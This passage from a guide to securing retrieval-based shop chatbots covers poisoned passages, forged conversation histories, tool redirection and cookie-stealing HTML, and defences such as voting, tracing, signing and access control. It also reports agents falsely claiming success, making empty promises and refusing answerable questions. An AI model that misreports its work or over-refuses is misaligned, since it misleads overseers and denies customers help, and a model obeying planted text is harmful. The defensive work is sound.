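1. The software divides the retrieved passages into groups, which can be as small as one passage each.
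2. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The software extracts keywords from the replies. It counts each keyword only once per reply, so a planted passage can't gain influence by repeating itself.
4. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough replies.
5. The model writes the final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A keyword needs a count of at least

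μ = min(α · n, β)

where n is the number of replies that contain an answer, and α and β are settings the operator chooses. When few passages contain an answer, αn lowers the requirement so that the software doesn't discard everything.

RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt-injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Without an attack, it correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For longer answers, a second version combines the model's predictions one token at a time instead of combining keywords, which lose too much information.

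Xiang and colleagues also considered attackers who know everything about the defence. They calculated the worst result that any planted passage could cause, rather than testing a few clever attacks. If the software chooses among fixed answers by vote, and the genuine passages put one answer more than m votes ahead of the next, m planted passages can't change the result, whatever they contain. A similar calculation for RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer on 38% of the RealtimeQA questions. Their main setting had one planted passage among ten.

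This guarantee is much stronger evidence than a test against one known attack. But RobustRAG had no guarantee of a correct answer on the other 62% of questions, though it might still answer many of them correctly. The guarantee also doesn't apply if attackers plant more passages than the calculation assumes. According to Xu and colleagues, RobustRAG is one of the few defences that have been tested against attackers who know how they work.

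Generating separate answers takes many model calls. When Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG with 50 retrieved passages, it needed 31–36 calls per question. Their accuracy results are unreliable, because it scored 5% on HotpotQA in the main test but 53% in a smaller repeat with the same voting rule, and they could not explain the difference.

### Voting in the returns example

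This example uses the earlier shop, whose real limit is 30 days, but its software now retrieves five passages (k = 5). The model answers from each passage separately, and passages that don't mention the limit produce no vote. The last column shows what happens if the operator instead gives the official returns page precedence over every other document.

| The five passages | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | Result of voting | Result with the returns page first |
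|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns page, terms and common questions all state 30 days; one planted; one on another subject | 3 | 1 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Only the returns page states 30 days; one planted; three on other subjects | 1 | 1 | Tie | 30 days |
| Only the returns page states 30 days; two planted; two on other subjects | 1 | 2 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Five planted; the returns page ranks sixth | 0 | 5 | 90 days | 30 days, if the software fetches the page separately |
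| Someone has changed the returns page to 90 days; terms and common questions still state 30; two on other subjects | 2 | 1 | 30 days | 90 days |

In the first row, voting defeats the one planted passage because three genuine documents repeat the policy. RobustRAG's keyword rule gives the same result. Four replies contain an answer, so with α = 0.5 and β = 3, a keyword must appear in at least two of them. The rule keeps "30 days", which appears in three replies, and drops "90 days", which appears in one.

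In the second row, only two replies contain an answer, and a keyword is kept if it appears in just one of them. Both figures therefore stay, and the model has to choose between them with no information about their sources. If a second passage is planted, the false figure wins the vote outright. This is a serious limitation for a company that states its policy in only one document. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable answer is possible only when the useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones.

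The software also has to count votes by document instead of by chunk. In the simulated water-bottle shop, neighbouring chunks overlapped by half, so one planted comment could appear in two of them and get two votes. Voting can also favour an outdated policy. If the shop changes its limit from 90 days to 30 on the returns page but forgets to update three older pages, the old limit gets more votes even without an attack.

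### Giving official documents precedence

A shop knows which page sets its returns policy, so it can mark that page as official and have the software look there first for questions about returns, rather than give all passages equal weight. If the page contains the answer, the software gives the model only that page.

The order of these steps matters because a rule applied only to the retrieved passages can miss the official page. In the fourth row of the table, the planted passages push the returns page out of the top five, so such a rule would miss it. The software has to search the official documents separately, much as it filters by tenant before ranking on a shared platform.

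Telling the model to prefer the official page is a weaker defense because the model still receives the planted text, which might be presented as a newer official policy. The system should therefore label a passage "official" only if its source is on the operator's list of approved documents, regardless of the passage's wording.

Giving the official document precedence moves the risk to that document. In the last row, an insider or intruder has changed the returns page, and the chatbot repeats the false limit. The owner's approval and the version history matter most in this case. Voting could help as a warning if the software alerted the owner when the returns page disagreed with the terms, instead of choosing the more common figure.

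Some questions have no official answer. If a review describes a made-up 20% student discount that no genuine document mentions, voting would accept the claim. Under a strict precedence rule, the chatbot would say it has no information about such a discount and refer the customer to a person. This is less convenient for her but keeps the chatbot from promising a discount that doesn't exist.

Xu and colleagues mention RA-RAG, a retrieval method that weights sources by their credibility, but they don't describe testing a rule that a company's own policy page always takes precedence. The comparison in the table is therefore based on reasoning about how the methods work. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG with web search in mind, where no single page has final authority. For a company's own policies, giving the official page precedence is simpler and probably safer.

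### Tracing a false answer

When a customer reports that the chatbot promised 90 days, the operator needs to find every passage that could produce the same answer again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a method for this called RAGForensics. It starts with the customer's question and the false answer:

1. The software repeats the search and retrieves the top k passages.
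2. A language model judges whether each passage leads to the reported false answer.
3. The software removes the flagged passages and searches again.
4. It repeats this until it has found k passages that don't support the false answer.

The software repeats the search because a planted passage in sixth place could move into the top five once those above it are removed. In the returns example, with three planted passages and k = 5, the first search finds those three, the returns policy and the exception for used goods. After the software removes the planted passages, the second search adds the page about refunds and two others. If none of them mentions 90 days, the trace ends.

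If no passage supports the false answer, the model may have invented it. Zhang and colleagues also use their method, RAGForensics, to distinguish invented answers from those supported by a passage. They tested it against two attacks designed to evade it and report that it still worked well.

The method finds the text responsible for an answer but doesn't show whether someone planted it. Last year's official policy could lead to the same false answer as a malicious review. A person should therefore check the flagged passages before deleting anything. The operator also has to remove a planted review from the website itself, or the next scheduled scrape will put it back in the knowledge base.

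A newer method looks for planted answers before the customer receives a reply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, call it TRACE. It measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the probability that the model will begin an answer:

influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the input, xᵢ is the vector for one of its tokens, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇, taken with respect to xᵢ, shows how much a small change in that vector would change the probability of y. TRACE collects the most influential words from each passage and looks for ones that recur in several passages. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur.

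The recurring words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted. TRACE identified part of that answer in about 90% of attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in at least 70% of those on HotpotQA. An operator could then search the whole knowledge base for the answer and check the results.

In a direct comparison on three small open models, TRACE detected 95–100% of attacks and RAGForensics detected 85–99%. TRACE was also faster, taking about 1–9 seconds per question compared with 5–17 for RAGForensics. But the comparison did not include false alarms. With settings meant to balance missed attacks against false alarms, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised an alarm on 13% of questions with no planted text.

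False alarms were more common when genuine documents agreed, rising to 39% in 17 cases where at least three passages supported the correct answer. Repeating a shop's returns policy in several places would make voting more reliable but might also trigger more false alarms from TRACE. The method is unlikely to catch a single planted passage, because it looks for words that recur in several passages. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't have when they use a commercial model through a plugin.

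### Why the operator needs retrieval logs

RAGForensics can repeat a search without a log, but the new search can find the planted text only if it is still in the knowledge base. If the attacker has deleted the review and the software has since collected the page again, the new search finds nothing wrong. The same can happen if the false text came from a live web search or from a page that the software copied directly into the context.

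A useful log therefore records what the model received at the time:

- the customer's question and any search queries the software made from it
- the text of each retrieved passage, with its source, version and score
- the message role under which the software inserted it
- the final answer and the time

Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined don't show the retrieved passages in their own logs. If the log links each answer to its passages, the operator can find every conversation that used the planted review and contact customers who may have received the wrong returns period, including those who haven't complained. Without that link, the operator can search old replies for "90 days" but can't tell which came from the review.

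## Protecting conversations, tools and customer records

Cleaning up the knowledge base doesn't stop a visitor from forging a promise in the conversation history, or a chatbot from looking up another customer's order. An operator can deal with such problems by having ordinary software enforce a rule whatever the customer types, for example by returning only the orders of the customer who is logged in. It can also write the rule in the system prompt, but that only makes the model more likely to follow it.

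| Failure | Rule that software can enforce | Similar request to the model | Why the request may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor forges an earlier reply | The server keeps the history or checks signatures | Ignore suspicious earlier messages | A forged message can look exactly like a real one |
| The chatbot reveals another customer's order | The database returns only the current customer's orders | Never discuss other customers | The order is already in the context |
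| A visitor redirects a tool | The software sets the recipient itself | Use only the approved channel | A persuasive message may override the instruction |
| A reply runs as code in a browser | The chat window displays replies as plain text | Do not write HTML | A visitor can ask for HTML anyway |
| The chatbot promises a refund that doesn't exist | The software sends text that staff wrote | Be accurate about refunds | The model may still invent the terms |

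Software can't enforce every rule. Deciding whether a question relates to water bottles takes judgement, so the operator has to leave that to a model. The software can still limit the cost of misuse by capping the number and length of replies.

### Keeping or signing the conversation history

The simplest protection against forged conversation histories is to keep the history on the server. The browser then sends only the customer's new message and a conversation ID. The server labels the message as coming from the user, adds it to its own record and passes the whole record to the model. Kaya and colleagues recommend this approach and note that a plugin can also use the model supplier's storage, such as OpenAI's Threads.

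Conversation identifiers also need protection, because a visitor who guesses one might open someone else's chat. The server should generate long random identifiers and check that each one belongs to the visitor's own session, unlike Eurostar's server, which accepted made-up identifiers.

If a plugin has to leave the history in the browser, it can sign each message with a secret that stays on the server. One standard method is HMAC, which computes a short code, or tag, from a message and a secret key. For message number i, the server computes

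tᵢ = HMAC(K, c ‖ i ‖ rᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here K is the secret key, c is the conversation's identifier, rᵢ is the message role, mᵢ is the text, and ‖ means joining the parts together. The browser stores each tag next to its message. When the browser sends the history back, the server recomputes each tag and compares it with the one it received.

Suppose the chatbot has told a visitor that the shop accepts returns within 30 days, and he changes this to 90 in the stored history. The server computes a tag for the altered text and rejects the request because this tag doesn't match the original. Even a small change to the text produces a completely different tag. The visitor can't compute a valid tag without the key, and a random guess at a 256-bit tag has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right.

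The tag covers each message's role as well as its text, so a visitor can't relabel his own message as a system message. It also covers the conversation's identifier, so he can't copy in a genuine reply from another chat, and the message number, so he can't change the order. The server also has to check every message, unlike Eurostar's, which checked only the latest one.

Separate tags for each message don't show whether a visitor has deleted the most recent ones, because all the remaining messages are genuine. A visitor could therefore erase a refusal and try again. The server can prevent this by recording how many messages the conversation contains.

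A valid signature doesn't make a message true. If a customer types that an employee promised her 90 days, the server signs her message whether or not the claim is true.

### Putting retrieved text under the tool role

Retrieved text belongs under the tool role, the lowest in the instruction hierarchy, so that a stranger's review doesn't carry the same authority as messages from the customer, the chatbot or the operator. Using this role in the simulated water-bottle shop made the planted comment less effective but did not stop it completely.

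The label that marks a text's source may have little effect on the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models identify the speaker largely by writing style. Text in the style of a chatbot's reply registered inside the models as 85–98% assistant text even when it was labeled as tool output.

The plugin's code usually sets the role, so an operator can't easily change it. But before choosing a plugin, the operator can ask the supplier which role it uses.

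### What stricter instructions achieve

In the UCSB simulation, the general instruction to refuse unrelated tasks was enough to stop ordinary user messages from making the chatbot write a program. An explicit ban on coding helped only against forged messages, which storing the conversation history on the server would prevent anyway.

The ban did not protect the Slack tool. With it, the chatbot posted the suspicious link in 3.7 of ten runs after an ordinary user message and in 7.1 of ten after a forged assistant message, about as often as with the hardened prompt alone.

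Tools need their own instructions. Kaya and colleagues had a language model rewrite these to include a general rule that the chatbot should ignore any text telling it to call a tool or change the tool's inputs. The model also added specific rules, such as using only the listed channel and topics for Slack messages. The rewritten instructions reduced attack success by 40–75%. With that reduction, an attack that works in 3.8 of ten runs would work in about one to two. The reviewers who accepted the study for a 2026 security conference noted that it was unclear how well the defence would work against attackers who adapt to it.

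Software could remove most of the remaining risk for this tool. The notifications always go to the same channel and concern a short list of topics, so the software can set the channel itself and reject any topic that isn't on the list. The model then can't post a link to the whole company. For a refund tool, the software could require an employee to approve refunds above a set amount.

A web search tool has to accept almost any query, so it is harder to restrict in this way. The operator has to rely more on instructions, or switch the tool off if customers don't need it.

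### Limiting access to customer records

A chatbot that looks up orders must get the customer's identity from the login system, because anyone can type another customer's name or e-mail address into the chat. When a customer logs in, her browser receives a token, a code that identifies her session. The server uses it to find her account without involving the model.

Suppose an order-tracking tool needs a customer number and an order number. If the model supplies both, a visitor who talks it into using someone else's customer number will get that person's order. In a safer design, the model supplies only the order number and the software takes the customer number from the login. The database then looks for an order where

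order number = number from the model, and customer number = number from the login

If the order belongs to someone else, the search finds nothing and the model has nothing to disclose.

On a platform that serves several companies, the same login determines the tenant, and the software filters documents by tenant before ranking them, as in the example of Alder and Birch. If a visitor hasn't logged in, the server can identify the tenant from the website she is using, but it should withhold all customer records.

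These checks add very little delay. Arceo and Narsing found that the checks added about 19 milliseconds to each search, most of it spent confirming the user's identity, while a commercial model took 3–7 seconds to write its reply.

Where the checks run also matters. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the filter prevented leaks even when a program on the user's side managed the searches and tool calls, but someone who tampered with that program could search without the filter. If the server manages the whole process, the user controls only the question. Having the server do this added about three seconds per reply, although they waited for each complete reply instead of displaying it as the model wrote it. They also recommend checking access again at every turn, because records from earlier turns stay in the conversation history.

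An ordinary access rule can also be more accurate than one based on AI. Liu and colleagues cite a test of 389 queries in which an AI filter judged which documents suited a user's role. The AI filter had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.93–0.94 for a simple fixed filter. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the filter's selections that were right with the share of the right items that it selected.

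Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent is harder to protect because it had to serve every customer who wrote to it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers a similar assistant that drafts replies to e-mails from different senders. It argues for deterministic access control, meaning fixed rules that always give the same result. The software could match the sender's address to a customer account and give the McKinsey agent only that account's records. An attacker can forge a sender's address, so the software should also send the reply only to the address on file.

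Some agents don't need to change records. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that the company T-Tech uses to answer questions about its referral programme. The agent's seven tools can read documents and customer records but can't change anything. When a request needs more authority, the agent passes it to a person.

### Displaying replies as text

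Output encoding addresses attacks like the one on Lenovo's Lena, which took a cookie from the browser. Access control would not have stopped that attack. Before the chat window displays a reply, the software replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML. For example, it replaces the sign that opens a tag with a code that makes the browser display the sign without starting a tag. The customer might see odd-looking text, but the browser doesn't run it.

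The software has to encode replies wherever they appear, including on a support agent's screen. If the operator wants bold text or links, the software can allow a few harmless formats and remove everything else. The software should also check addresses against a list of approved websites, because a customer can still copy a phishing address after it has been encoded. Operators can also set session cookies so that browsers hide them from scripts, which limits the damage if the encoding fails somewhere.

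### Checking answers against the official policy

None of these controls prevents the chatbot from giving a customer the wrong returns period. The operator can require the chatbot to support any answer about returns with a sentence quoted from the official policy, and a program can catch invented quotations by checking each one word for word against the original.

However, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that an answer supported by a source can still be wrong if the source is wrong. If the program accepts quotations from any retrieved passage, a quotation from a planted review that promises 90 days will pass. The program should therefore accept quotations only from official pages. Even then, the chatbot might quote the general 30-day rule to a customer whose used bottle falls under an exception.

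A model can also check its own draft before sending it. Stoianov and colleagues tested this on 500 conversations that T-Tech's older chatbot had passed to human staff. GPT-5.5 wrote a draft, compared it with the retrieved evidence and the company's rules, and then wrote a final answer. The check reduced the share of answers that made unsupported claims or broke rules from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the share that addressed the customer's need fell from 86.0% to 82.9%.

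These two shares are calculated from different totals, because the model gave a written answer in only about 71% of conversations. Per 100 conversations, the check prevented roughly one bad answer, while three more replies missed what the customer needed. GPT-5.5 also judged the answers, so the check and the count may have missed the same errors.

Training had a larger effect but also a larger drawback. Stoianov and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, by rewarding it for claims that its evidence supported. After training, only 8.6% of its answers had such problems, and it gave written answers in 88.9% of conversations, but only 71.5% of its replies addressed the customer's need.

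### Declining to answer

A chatbot that answers only when a document supports the answer won't confirm a made-up student discount, but it will also decline some questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined even though they had enough information. The average rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and 21.3% for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

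Commercial products also refuse to answer questions when the retrieved text contains the answer. In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), these refusals made up a third of one product's failures. A test that counts only false answers would miss them.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an instruction to decline with a separate check on the answer. With both in place, three older OpenAI models answered 0–4% of a set of 50 questions when they should have declined. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered, and the instruction alone had already reduced their false answers to zero. For GPT-3.5, adding the check lowered the rate of false answers from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question.

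A strict rule can block more good answers when the company's documents are incomplete. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims by T-Tech's human staff against the documents and records available to the AI agent, and found full support for only 74.8% of them. Many of the other claims may well have been true, since staff could see records that the agent couldn't. A chatbot that declined whenever it lacked full support would have withheld them. T-Tech used the claims without full support to find gaps in its documents and tools.

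### Fixed text and transfer to a person

For questions about prices and refunds, the software can send text that staff have written in advance. The model only identifies the subject of the question, and the software sends the approved text with any figures filled in from the price database. A customer may get the text for the wrong subject, but she won't get an invented discount. The model shouldn't add anything to this text, because the addition could contradict it.

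A model trained to imitate staff's standard answers still needs other safeguards against unsupported claims and rule-breaking. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent this way. It followed the standard answers more closely than the version they finally chose, but 23.5% of its answers had unsupported claims or broke rules, compared with 8.6% for the chosen version. In a live trial, it also closed fewer conversations without human help (78.6% compared with 84.4%).

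A chatbot that can't answer should pass the customer to a person, and the transfer has to actually happen. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four models as support agents. In one setup, 27.3% of the commitments the models volunteered were empty promises that a colleague or the team would act. When the models could create real support tickets, these promises fell to zero. The software can also display a case number only after the ticket system has issued one, which would prevent invented numbers like the one Meta's assistant gave Daniel Fisk Bennett.

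The chatbot also has to recognise which customers need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and directs them to the right department. In tests, more than 90% of its transfers were justified, and it transferred more than 90% of the customers who needed a person. Up to one in ten of those customers could still have been left with the chatbot, and a button that always leads to a person would help them.

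Transferring more conversations to staff increases their workload, but a better chatbot can reduce both errors and workload. In an eight-day test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, T-Tech's new agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a staff member, compared with 63.3% for the older chatbot. Reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations and 25.9% of the older one's. In a separate review, 0.7% of the new agent's conversations contained a critical error.

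A conversation can close without the problem being solved, but the share of customers who contacted support again within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. The test compared two complete systems for a single subject, so it doesn't show how much any one check contributed.

### A test plan

An operator can test all these controls on a copy of its chatbot, using invented customers and documents so that a failure doesn't expose anyone's data.

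| Test | What the tester does | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Asks how to return an item under the "90-day policy" | The chatbot corrects the period to 30 days |
| No answer available | Asks about a student discount that no document mentions | It declines and offers a person |
| Ordinary questions | Asks questions that the official pages answer | It answers correctly; the tester counts every refusal |
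| Planted documents | Adds one, three and then five false passages about returns | It still gives 30 days, and the log shows which passages the software retrieved |
| Two tenants | Logs in as a customer of one company and asks for the other's prices | The software retrieves nothing that belongs to the other company |
| Two customers | Asks for another customer's order by its number | The tool returns nothing |
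| Altered history | Changes an earlier reply in the browser's request | The server rejects the request or ignores the change |
| Formatted reply | Asks for an answer that contains harmless HTML | The customer's and support agent's screens both display it as text |

Writing enough good questions takes time. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes software that can use any knowledge base to generate questions a chatbot should not answer. The questions are of six types, including questions with false premises and questions the documents don't answer.

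In the test with two tenants, each company's documents should contain made-up facts that appear nowhere else, such as a price of $41.37. If one company's chatbot mentions the other's price, the tester knows the price came from that other company's documents, even if the wording has changed. The tester should also check the retrieval log, because a private passage may reach the model without appearing in the reply.

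The test should also include permitted searches, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would pass. Arceo and Narsing ran 300 permitted searches alongside their searches for other tenants' documents.

If the chatbot can take actions, the tester has to check the company's records instead of trusting the reply. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported success when the system's records showed otherwise. The rate of these false reports ranged from 13% to 89% across models. In one set of tests, it was 3% where an independent process could check the agent's actions and 44–52% elsewhere.

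Someone who knows how the defences work should write the planted passages and prompt injections. Xu and colleagues recommend testing each control separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as keys. They also recommend reporting each control's effects on usefulness and speed along with the attack results.

Ten failed attempts, as with the planted comment in the simulated shop, are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack fails in all of 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is no higher than about 1%. This limit applies only to the kinds of attack that the tester tried. The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the model, system prompt or plugin, since DPD blamed its chatbot's insults on an update from the day before.
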